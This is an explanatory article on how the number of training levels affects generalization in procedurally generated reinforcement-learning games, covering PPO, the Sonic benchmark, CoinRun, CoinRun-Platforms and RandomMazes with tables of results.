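# How the number of training levels affects generalization in procedurally generated games

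## Training and testing agents on generated levels

In a procedurally generated game, a program builds each level from a number called the seed and can build as many levels as needed. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error, use these games to test how well skills learned on some levels carry over to others. They train an agent on a chosen number of levels, test it on levels that were not used in training, and compare its scores on the two sets. Both scores change with the number of training levels, often by a lot.

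For years, researchers usually trained and tested agents in the same environments, which gave them little idea of how an agent would do anywhere else, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The Atari games that served as the standard benchmark always started from the same state, and the same actions always had the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes agents that reached top scores in these games by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen.

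### Agents, policies and PPO

An agent is the program that plays the game. At each timestep it receives an observation, usually the current image of the game, and picks an action. The game then advances one step and may give a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action, and in all this work the policy is a neural network. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of sixteen generated games in which the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and there are 15 actions.

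An episode is one attempt at a level, from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the character starts at the far left and must get past saws, monsters and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and the episode ends when the agent takes it, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The agent's average return is therefore proportional to the share of levels it solves. During training, algorithms usually give later rewards slightly less weight. CoinRun's discount factor is 0.999 per timestep, so a coin 500 timesteps away counts for about 61 percent of its value.

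Most of the experiments on level count train the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating the policy. The agent plays for a while with its current policy and records what happens. The algorithm then estimates an advantage $A$ for each recorded action, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected from that state. It goes over the record several times, making actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

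Reusing the record is risky, because it came from the old policy and becomes a worse guide as the new one moves away. PPO limits the movement. If $r$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, the algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $r$ off at the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective offers no further gain from making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before, or a bad one less than 0.8 times. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. In CoinRun each round of play covers 256 copies of the game for 256 timesteps apiece, and the algorithm passes over those 65,536 timesteps three times before the agent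 plays again. Nothing in the procedure refers to levels outside the training set. PPO raises the return on whatever levels the agent happens to play.

Two image networks recur throughout the literature. Nature-CNN, named after the journal where Mnih and colleagues published their Atari agent in 2015, has three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) built the deeper IMPALA-CNN for *IMPALA*, a system for training agents across many machines. The network has 15 convolutional layers in three stages. Each stage has one convolutional layer, a step that halves the image's height and width, and two residual blocks. A residual block adds the output of two convolutional layers to the block's input, which makes deep networks easier to train.

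The networks differ mostly in depth. The original IMPALA network had 1.6 million parameters (adjustable weights), against 1.2 million for the two-layer network that Espeholt and colleagues compared it with. Most of the parameters can be outside the convolutional layers. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026) describes a widened version for larger images in which 80 percent of the 4.4 million parameters are in the one layer that condenses the last stage's output into 256 numbers. IMPALA-CNN became Procgen's default after Nature-CNN hardly learned to play at all in tests.

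### From seed to level

A level is one playable instance of a game. Its seed starts a random number generator, which the level-building program uses for every choice. For a CoinRun level, the program first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and the placement of obstacles. In Maze, it draws a size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells and lays out the corridors. In StarPilot, a scrolling shooter, it determines which enemies appear and when. Backgrounds and the appearance of objects also vary.

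The same seed always generates the same level. In Procgen, the seed also determines what happens during play, so the same actions on the same level lead to the same result. Even the enemies in Chaser, which seem to move at random, follow a sequence that depends on the seed.

Researchers can control exactly how many distinct levels are in the training set, the level count $N$, by choosing how many seeds to use. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion. To train on 500 levels, researchers draw 500 seeds and pick one of them at random for each episode. In the "unlimited" condition, each episode uses a new seed instead, and Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun agents encountered about two million different levels this way in a full training run. Held-out levels, the ones the agent never trains on, come from the same generator with other seeds. The training and held-out sets therefore differ in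 difficulty only by chance, which no one could guarantee for two sets of hand-designed levels.

Two settings control which levels Procgen generates. PyTorch's documentation lists them as the first level and the number of levels, where setting the number to 0 removes the limit. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the usual pattern of training on 200 levels starting at 0 and testing on an unlimited number starting at 200. Other researchers test on the full distribution without removing the training levels. The overlap makes no practical difference, since 500 training levels are only about one 8.6-millionth of the levels CoinRun can produce.

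### The contextual Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of a task in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Each level of a game is one MDP (strictly, a partially observed MDP if the image omits part of the state). A generated game is a family of MDPs, which requires a separate model.

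*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) extends the MDP with a set of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each context $c$, all with the same states and actions. The context stays fixed for an episode, and the paper studies the case where the learner cannot see it. Its main example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on traits such as age and location, which the site does not know at the start. The learner repeatedly encounters a small number of contexts and has to work out which one it is in.

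Generalization to new contexts is a different problem, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) adapted the model to it in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the main reference work on the subject. They built on a version in which the context is a fixed part of the state. For Procgen the translation is direct: each game is one contextual MDP, the context is the seed, and the context distribution $p(c)$ is uniform over all seeds. The agent trains on $N$ contexts $c_1, \dots, c_N$ drawn from $p(c)$. Write $R(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $c$. Training pushes up the average over the sample,

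$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i),$$

while the quantity of interest is the average over the whole distribution,

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[R(\pi, c)\big].$$

The policy that does best on average in the training contexts may not do best on average in new ones. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), whose version of the model the survey uses, illustrate this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through one window after another, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. On a fixed set of training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will sometimes misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95 percent of new maps correctly, peeking through windows works better. With enough training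 zoos, the robot learns to read new maps reliably, and the map becomes the better strategy in new zoos too. The number of training contexts can therefore affect which strategy is best in a new context, as well as how well the agent carries it out.

The framework does not guarantee generalization by itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct a family of MDPs in which experience with some members is useless for the others, so any success depends on structure that the levels share. Researchers still use the framework. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) treats each Procgen level as a context, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) reports that most work on zero-shot generalization tries to build some notion of context into its methods.

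The survey also explains why researchers have focused so much on the number of training levels. When a seed controls everything about a level, a researcher cannot train on narrow gaps and test on wide ones, or change the enemies and keep the layout. According to Kirk and colleagues, only the size of the training set can vary meaningfully between experimental protocols. They consider this a drawback of purely generated benchmarks, because when an agent fails on new levels, researchers cannot tell which feature of those levels caused the failure.

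### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

A researcher estimates each term by running the trained agent for many episodes. The test is zero-shot, meaning the agent gets no data from the held-out levels beforehand and no further training on them. It can still react to what it observes within an episode.

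Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the Nature-CNN network on 500 levels. Averaged over five training runs, the agents solved 98 percent of training levels and 71 percent of held-out ones, a gap of 27 percentage points. They measured each score over 10,000 episodes, which keeps the sampling error below half a point, so chance in the choice of test episodes cannot explain the gap. A policy fixed before the training levels were drawn would have an expected gap of zero. The gap comes from training, which fitted the policy to those 500 levels in ways that did not carry over to new ones.

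A small gap between training and test scores is harder to interpret than a large one. The agent may have learned skills that work on any level, or it may play so badly on its training levels that its score can hardly drop on new ones. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy will probably have a gap of 0. Cobbe and colleagues found that in some Procgen games, the gap after training on 500 levels was small only because both scores were poor.

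*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports results for agents trained with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million timesteps, a fairly short run. The gap between training and held-out scores was close to zero in both StarPilot (−0.23) and CoinRun (0.02), but only the StarPilot result is good evidence of a skill that transfers. The StarPilot agents scored 18.35 on held-out levels, eleven times the score of random play. The CoinRun agents scored 5.72 out of a possible 10, and according to the Procgen paper, an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 5 in that game.

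The test score equals the training score minus the gap. A method can raise the test score by improving play on the training levels or by shrinking the gap. But it can also shrink the gap merely by lowering the training score, so Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by test score first, with the gap as a supplement. That seems right, and it is a reason for papers to report all three numbers.

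### Level count and training length

The number of training levels is separate from the amount of training. Total timesteps measure how long the agent plays across all levels, and dividing them by the number of levels gives the average timesteps per level. The table lists this average for the CoinRun experiments of Cobbe and colleagues, who trained every agent for 256 million timesteps, and for the two settings recommended in the Procgen paper.

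| Experiment | Level count | Total timesteps | Timesteps per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, smallest set | 100 | 256 million | 2,560,000 |
| CoinRun, largest finite set | 16,000 | 256 million | 16,000 |
| CoinRun, unlimited levels | about 2 million met | 256 million | about 128 |
| Procgen, easy mode | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 |
| Procgen, hard mode | 500 | 200 million | 400,000 |

A capable CoinRun agent needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a level. Even at 500 timesteps per episode, an agent with 100 training levels has time for about 5,000 attempts at each, while an agent with 16,000 levels has time for about 32. With unlimited levels, an agent attempts each level only once. Procgen's hard setting has more training levels than its easy setting, but it also gives agents more practice on each level and is more difficult, so comparing the two settings does not isolate the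 effect of the number of levels.

Adding levels while holding the total number of training timesteps fixed, as Cobbe and colleagues did, increases variety but also reduces repetition of each level. Holding the timesteps per level fixed avoids this, but then an agent with more levels also trains for longer. At CoinRun's 2.56 million timesteps per level, a set of 16,000 levels would take 41 billion timesteps. Most published curves use a fixed total, so they show how more levels affect an agent with a given training budget. An agent with a larger budget could have a different curve.

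## Sonic: 47 training levels and 11 held-out levels

Researchers can also hold out levels in a hand-designed game. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) did this with Sonic the Hedgehog, a series of platform games in which the player runs and jumps through levels, mostly from left to right. They wanted a benchmark with separate training and test levels, as is normal in supervised learning. Their agents learned something on the training levels that helped on the test levels, but it is difficult to say how much it helped because there were only 58 levels.

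### Levels and rewards

The benchmark uses three Sega Genesis games: *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2*, and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. Each game is divided into zones, and most zones have two or three acts. Acts in the same zone tend to share textures and objects but have different layouts. Each act counts as one level. Nichol and colleagues left out acts that consisted only of a boss fight or did not work with their reward function.

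The test levels consist of one act from each of 11 randomly chosen zones that have more than one act, which leaves 47 levels for training. The training set therefore includes at least one other act from every test level's zone. For example, agents train on Acts 1 and 3 of Green Hill Zone and are tested on Act 2. The test levels mostly contain familiar objects and textures in new layouts.

An agent's reward is proportional to how far right it gets, scaled so that reaching the end of any level is worth 9,000 points. A speed bonus falls from 1,000 points to zero over 4,500 timesteps, or about five minutes of play. Episodes can last no longer than that, and they also end when Sonic loses a life. The scaling makes long and short levels comparable, but some are still much harder than others. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to turn back and go left, which lowers the reward, and an average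 player needs 20 to 30 seconds to return to the same score. Nichol and colleagues stopped penalizing their own agents for going backwards, but the agents still had to learn when to do it.

### A million timesteps on each test level

Agents can train on the 47 levels with no time limit. They then play each test level for 1 million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and can keep learning throughout. They are not allowed to carry anything over from one test level to another. The score for a level is the average return over all episodes in that period, and the overall score is the average across the 11 levels.

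An agent gets a million timesteps on each held-out level, so the test is not zero-shot. No episode exceeds 4,500 timesteps, so the agent has at least 222 attempts at each level. Nichol and colleagues wanted a task that was easier than zero-shot play but harder than learning with no time limit. They chose a million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

An agent can get a high score on a new level by playing well from the start or by learning the level quickly, and the score does not show which. Nichol and colleagues acknowledge that mastering a Sonic level involves some memorization, so an algorithm could do well on their benchmark by memorizing quickly but do poorly on other tasks.

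### Scores with and without the training levels

Nichol and colleagues ran three algorithms, PPO, Rainbow and JERK, on the test levels with no earlier training. Rainbow is an improved version of deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward from each possible action. JERK is a short script that has no neural network and doesn't use the screen image. It runs right, jumping at random, backs up when it stops making progress, and replays its best button sequences more and more often.

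*Gotta Learn Fast* also tested "joint" versions of PPO and Rainbow, which trained a single network on all 47 training levels and then used it as the starting point for training on each test level. Joint PPO ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four for each level, and averaged their updates so that every level had equal weight. For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

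| Player | Average score over the test period | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO from scratch | 1,488.8 | 1,755.1 |
| JERK | 1,904.0 | 2,306.8 |
| Rainbow from scratch | 2,748.6 | 3,706.3 |
| Joint Rainbow | 2,969.2 | 3,704.2 |
| Joint PPO | 3,127.9 | 3,926.3 |
| Humans | 7,438.2 | – |

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score, so some of what it learned on the training levels helped on the held-out levels. The benefit for Rainbow is doubtful, because its average score rose by about 220 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and its final score did not rise. Joint PPO, the best algorithm, beat Rainbow trained from scratch by only 14 percent and scored less than half as high as the human players.

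The averages combine levels with very different results. On Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, joint training raised PPO's score from 2,478 to 8,769. On Act 3 of Star Light Zone, it lowered the score from 2,134 to 1,445. On Act 1 of Hydrocity Zone, Rainbow finished every run at 867.2, with or without joint training, presumably because it got stuck at the same obstacle each time. JERK, which doesn't use the screen image, finished at 3,896 on that level.

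### Comparing training and test levels

At the end of joint training, PPO averaged 5,083.6 points on the training levels. After fine-tuning (further training on each test level), it averaged 3,926.3 on the test levels. The difference of 1,157 points is not a clean measure of the generalization gap, because the test score includes the benefit of a million timesteps of practice on each test level. The training score also comes from one policy that has to handle 47 levels, while each test score comes from a policy specialized in a single level. Rainbow averaged 3,151.7 on the training levels after joint training and 3,704.2 on the test levels after fine-tuning, but this negative gap does not mean that it generalizes to new levels better than it learns the training levels.

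The two sets of levels may also differ in difficulty. Joint PPO scored above 9,000 on nine of its training levels and below 2,000 on nine others. The standard deviation across the 47 levels is about 3,000 points, so a random split into 47 and 11 levels would typically produce averages about 1,000 points apart, even for an agent that played both sets equally well. Comparing acts from the same zone does not solve the problem. Joint PPO trained on both Acts 2 and 3 of Spring Yard Zone, and scored 9,307 on one and 2,608 on the other.

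Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to measuring a true gap. Using the same benchmark, they trained agents to a score of about 5,000 on the 47 training levels, then tested them zero-shot on the 11 held-out levels. Agents with the Nature-CNN network scored 1,052 and those with IMPALA-CNN scored 1,130. The training and test scores are not strictly comparable because the test episodes began at various points within the levels, and an agent that starts halfway through a level has less ground left to cover. That probably accounts for some of the drop of almost four-fifths, but hardly all of it.

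The agents did worse on new levels partly because they relied on the wrong parts of the image. Song and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a policy's choices, and found that the agents relied heavily on the timer in the corner of the screen and also responded to clouds and textures in the background. All of these change as Sonic advances, so an agent can use them to work out where it is on a level it knows, but they are a poor guide to a new one. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still learned to score 5,000 on the training levels. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised test scores by only about 10 percent, to 1,141 and 1,250, so most of the drop must have other causes.

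More training on the same 47 levels did not fix the problem either. Nichol and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the joint PPO agent from different stages of its training on each test level. The fine-tuned results stopped improving after about 50 million timesteps of joint training, roughly a million per level, although the agent continued to improve on the training levels. The researchers suggest that overfitting begins at this point. Zero-shot scores barely rose after the first few million timesteps. So for most of those 50 million timesteps, joint training made the agent a better starting point for fine-tuning on a new level, but hardly any better at playing one immediately.

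### The Retro Contest

OpenAI also held a public contest based on the benchmark from April to June 2018. It published the rules in *Retro Contest* (2018) and the outcome in *Retro Contest: Results* (2018). Contestants could train on any data they liked, and their agents then had a million timesteps on each test level.

The contest drew 923 registered teams, of which 229 submitted an agent. During the contest, OpenAI ranked the agents on five rough levels it had made with a level editor. Teams submitted about 20 times on average and saw a score and a video each time, so they could easily tune their agents to those five levels. For the final ranking, OpenAI therefore tested the top ten entries on 11 new levels made by skilled designers, with three runs on each level. Their order changed only slightly.

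| Entry | Final contest score | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | Joint PPO, modified |
| mistake | 4,446 | Rainbow from scratch, modified |
| aborg | 4,430 | Joint PPO, modified, with extra training levels |
| OpenAI baseline | 4,070 | Joint PPO |
| OpenAI baseline | 3,843 | Joint Rainbow |
| OpenAI baseline | 3,498 | Rainbow from scratch |

The winning team beat OpenAI's joint PPO baseline by 15 percent. It used colour images, allowed more button combinations, and rewarded the agent for reaching screens it had not seen. The runner-up, a team called "mistake", did not use the training levels. It adjusted Rainbow's settings, added a layer to the network, and scored 948 points more than OpenAI's version. Joint training had raised OpenAI's Rainbow score by only 345 points, and the team found that it made their own agent worse. OpenAI was surprised that some of the best entries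 were tuned versions of its baselines.

Alexandre Borghi's third-place entry came closest to testing whether more levels help. He added training levels from the Sonic games for the Game Boy Advance and the Master System. But he also changed the network and tuned the settings for fast learning, so his result does not show what the extra levels contributed.

### Why the Sonic levels cannot give a curve

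A researcher could train agents on 5, 10, 20 and 47 Sonic levels and plot the test scores. The curve would have to end at 47 levels, or at 57 if only one were held out for testing. The researcher couldn't find out whether 500 levels would be enough, or how well an agent would do with unlimited levels.

The measurable part of the curve would also be unreliable. A set of ten training levels might happen to contain mostly easy ones, or ones that resemble the test levels. The usual remedy is to repeat the experiment with new sets and average the results, but sets drawn from the same 58 levels would soon overlap. A larger test set would reduce the noise in the test scores but leave fewer levels for training.

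Three members of the Sonic team, Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman, later developed CoinRun with Karl Cobbe and Taehoon Kim. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) recalls that agents in the contest kept failing to generalize from the limited training data. In their paper on Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues say they moved on from Sonic because agents struggled to generalize from so few levels and because progress was hard to measure. With CoinRun's generator, researchers were no longer limited to a fixed set of levels.

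## CoinRun: test scores from 100 levels to an unlimited supply

CoinRun generates its levels, so Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI could use it to measure how test scores change with the number of training levels, which they could not do with only 58 Sonic levels. They trained agents on nine training sets, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, and tested them on new levels. They did the same with two other generated games, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes. In all three games, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and this gap almost disappeared as the number of training levels grew. That took a few thousand levels in one game and about 64,000 in another.

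### The game and the experiment

CoinRun resembles Sonic but is much simpler. Cobbe and colleagues designed it so that existing algorithms could learn to play nearly all of its levels well, given enough levels and training. A low test score on CoinRun is therefore unlikely to mean that the game is too hard for the algorithm, whereas on Sonic it could.

The generator picks each of the three difficulty settings equally often. Agents can learn the basics on easy levels before they can survive the hard ones, so the mixture works as a curriculum. The researchers could have adjusted the mixture to each agent's current skill, but they kept it fixed for simplicity.

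An agent needs to know its own speed to time a jump, but a single image does not show movement. Cobbe and colleagues therefore painted two small squares in the upper left corner of the image, one showing the agent's horizontal velocity and the other its vertical velocity. This lets CoinRun agents play well without memory of earlier timesteps. Agents that had to work out their speed from several consecutive images, or with a network that has memory, also learned the game but generalized less well.

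The eight finite training sets had 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000 levels. Every agent trained for 256 million timesteps.

The researchers ran the whole experiment five times and drew new training sets each time. The variation between runs therefore includes the effect of which levels were drawn. Nichol and colleagues could not measure this effect with their single set of 47 Sonic levels.

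### Scores for the two networks

For each network, the table gives the percentage of new levels that agents solved and the gap in percentage points between that score and their score on training levels.

| Level count | Nature-CNN test | Nature-CNN gap | IMPALA-CNN test | IMPALA-CNN gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.79 | 32.7 | 66.58 | 32.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.35 | 11.8 | 95.87 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 87.58 | 1.7 | 97.77 | 0.3 |
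| Unlimited | 90.04 | 0.8 | 98.29 | −0.2 |

Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN agents did equally well on new levels after training on 100 levels. After training on 4,000, IMPALA-CNN agents were more than 17 points ahead, and they solved more new levels than Nature-CNN agents trained on an unlimited supply.

Many CoinRun levels are easy, which helps explain how agents trained on only 100 levels could solve two-thirds of new ones. In the first version of their paper, Cobbe and colleagues tested the agents only on levels of the highest difficulty, and those trained on 100 levels solved 30 percent of them. Since each difficulty makes up a third of all levels, these agents must have solved about 85 percent of new levels at the two lower difficulties. The next table compares training scores across all difficulties with test scores on the hardest levels.

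| Level count | Nature-CNN training | Nature-CNN hardest test levels | IMPALA-CNN training | IMPALA-CNN hardest test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 30.46 | 99.39 | 30.35 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 36.56 | 99.16 | 54.84 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 39.40 | 97.71 | 66.41 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 43.32 | 97.82 | 78.71 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 50.57 | 97.70 | 87.23 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 61.17 | 98.13 | 93.30 |
| 12,000 | 89.11 | 67.62 | 98.14 | 94.20 |
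| 16,000 | 89.24 | 70.25 | 98.04 | 94.39 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 77.16 | 98.11 | 95.51 |

The hardest-level test scores in this table reflect harder levels than the training scores do, so the difference between them is not a generalization gap. Even with unlimited levels, where agents have no fixed set to overfit, the two Nature-CNN scores are almost 14 points apart for this reason. The code that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues released also draws its test levels only from the highest difficulty, so results from running it unchanged are comparable to these lower scores.

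The two networks benefit from extra levels at different points. On the hardest levels, going from 1,000 to 2,000 training levels adds 12 points for IMPALA-CNN and 4 for Nature-CNN. Going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds 1 point for IMPALA-CNN and 9 for Nature-CNN. A researcher who stopped at 2,000 levels might conclude that more levels hardly help Nature-CNN, even though most of its improvement comes after that point.

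Nature-CNN's training score also falls as the training set grows, from 99 percent with 100 levels to 89 percent with 8,000. Between 100 and 16,000 levels, the gap between its training and test scores on the full range of difficulties narrows by 31 points, 21 from better play on new levels and 10 from worse play on training levels. IMPALA-CNN's training score drops by less than 2 points over the same increase in levels, so its gap narrows almost entirely because it plays new levels better.

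### How many levels are enough

Cobbe and colleagues found that Nature-CNN overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000. With IMPALA-CNN, the gap between training and test scores was already down to 1.8 points at 4,000 levels, for reasons related to the network's size and depth.

The number of levels needed to close the gap also depends on how small a gap counts as closed. If the limit is 2 points, 4,000 levels are enough for IMPALA-CNN, and Nature-CNN needs between 4,000 and 16,000. If the limit is 1 point, IMPALA-CNN needs more than 4,000 levels and Nature-CNN needs more than 16,000.

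The difference between a network's test score and the score it reaches with unlimited levels is a better guide to whether to add levels than the gap between its training and test scores, which can shrink because the training score falls. With 4,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN is 2.4 points below its unlimited score and Nature-CNN is 11.7 points below. Nature-CNN needs 16,000 levels to get within 2.5 points, about four times as many as IMPALA-CNN.

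Agents need even more training levels to generalize to harder test levels. On the highest difficulty, IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 4,000 levels still score 8 points below those trained on unlimited levels. Across the full range of difficulties, the gap is 2.4 points, but the agents trained on 4,000 levels fail more than twice as often, on 4.1 percent of new levels compared with 1.7 percent.

### CoinRun with up to 100,000 levels

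A second experiment on the original version of CoinRun extended the range to 100,000 levels. The researchers trained two models for each level count, using a network with five convolutional layers and no memory. They trained their main agent for about 2 billion timesteps, eight times as long as Cobbe and colleagues, and presumably trained these models for the same number of timesteps. They estimated each score from 10,000 episodes. The table gives the average percentage of levels completed by the two models.

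| Level count | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| 300 | 99.8 | 67.3 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 74.2 | 25.5 |
| 3,000 | 99.6 | 90.1 | 9.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 1.9 |
| 30,000 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 0.2 |

The test score rose by 11 points between 100 and 1,000 levels, by 23 between 1,000 and 10,000, and by 2 between 10,000 and 100,000. The two models trained on each number of levels scored within 2.4 points of each other on new levels, so variation between training runs doesn't explain the steep middle part of the curve. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 levels added few points but cut the share of new levels that agents failed from 2.5 percent to 0.7 percent.

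These results are close to those for IMPALA-CNN at both ends of the range the two experiments share. With 100 training levels, the longer training did not help agents on new levels. They completed 63 percent, compared with about 67 percent in the earlier experiment. The networks and batch sizes also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the extra training did any harm.

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, tested the Procgen version of CoinRun, which is harder because it leaves out the velocity squares. They trained PPO agents for 100 million timesteps on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, using the same type of image network as in IMPALA, and found that zero-shot scores improved with more levels. Agents with more training levels also did better after 2 million timesteps of practice on each new level, as Sonic agents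 had done after joint training. There were only 20 test levels, so each counted for 5 percent of the score, and the results support the direction of the curve but give little information about its exact shape.

### CoinRun-Platforms

In CoinRun-Platforms, several coins are scattered across the platforms of a larger level. The agent gets 1 point for each coin and another 9 for collecting them all. An episode ends when the agent collects every coin, dies or reaches 1,000 timesteps. The agent has to avoid moving monsters and sometimes retrace its steps to find the remaining coins.

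To keep the agent from searching the same places again, Cobbe and colleagues added a long short-term memory (LSTM) network to IMPALA-CNN. The LSTM carries information from one timestep to the next, so the agent can remember where it has been. They also increased training to 2 billion timesteps because the game is much harder than CoinRun. The scores are average returns over three runs.

| Level count | Training | Test | Gap |
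|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

Agents trained on 100 levels scored more than six times as much on those levels as on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Even with the gap closed, adding more levels raised the test score by another 40 percent, from 11.38 to 15.89 with unlimited levels.

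The training score falls at first, from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, and then rises steadily along with the test score. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set usually lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to the curriculum that a large set of levels provides. An agent with many levels is more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another, including from easy levels to hard ones. With a small set, it can probably learn each level separately. The score may be lowest at 1,600 levels because that is too many to learn separately but too few to provide much of a curriculum.

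None of these agents had finished learning. With unlimited levels, the score stopped rising after about 6 billion timesteps, at around 20. The gap at 6,400 levels therefore comes from a partly trained agent that scores less than 12. With three times as much training, the agent would have more opportunity to fit those particular levels, and the gap could widen again.

### RandomMazes

RandomMazes has very simple graphics and rules. The agent moves one cell at a time through a square maze and gets a reward if it reaches the goal within 500 timesteps. Each side of the maze is between 3 and 25 cells long, with every length equally likely. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it, which is 13 percent of the largest maze, so Cobbe and colleagues again gave it an LSTM.

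The table shows the percentage of mazes that agents solved, averaged over three runs. The last column comes from the first version of the paper, which tested agents only on mazes with sides longer than 20 cells.

| Level count | Training | Test, all sizes | Gap | Test, largest mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 24.0 | 37.03 |
| 2,000 | 93.57 | 74.08 | 19.5 | 44.71 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 | 15.2 | 49.57 |
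| 8,000 | 98.47 | 83.33 | 15.1 | 59.46 |
| 16,000 | 99.19 | 87.49 | 11.7 | 67.05 |
| 32,000 | 98.62 | 93.07 | 5.6 | 79.54 |
| 64,000 | 98.64 | 97.71 | 0.9 | 92.25 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | 0.0 | 96.39 |
| 256,000 | 98.97 | 99.21 | −0.2 | 97.28 |
| Unlimited | 98.83 | 99.36 | −0.5 | 97.83 |

With 16,000 training levels, the gap between training and test scores was 11.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the same image network in CoinRun. It fell below 1 point only at 64,000 levels and disappeared by 128,000. Each doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 levels added between 3.7 and 6 points to the test score. The gap hardly changed between 4,000 and 8,000 levels because the training score rose as much as the test score.

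The largest mazes need even more training levels. Agents trained on 64,000 mazes solved 92 percent of new large mazes, while agents trained on unlimited levels solved 98 percent. The smallest mazes have few possible layouts, so different seeds sometimes produce the same maze. Some test mazes are therefore probably copies of training mazes, which slightly raises the score for all sizes.

### Why mazes need so many levels

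When Cobbe and colleagues announced the CoinRun results, they listed the relationship between a game's complexity and the number of levels it requires as a question for future research. Visual complexity is a poor guide, since RandomMazes looks much simpler than CoinRun but needs far more levels.

The limited view in the maze game is one likely reason. A CoinRun agent can always make progress by heading right and dealing with the obstacles it sees. In a large maze, the agent usually cannot see the goal and has to search for it. If it has seen the maze many times, it can recognize a stretch of corridor and take the route that worked before, but in a new maze it needs a search strategy and has to remember which passages it has tried. The otter-finding robot of Ghosh and colleagues had a similar choice between reading maps and peeking through windows. Training rewards memorizing routes as long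 as there are few enough mazes to memorize.

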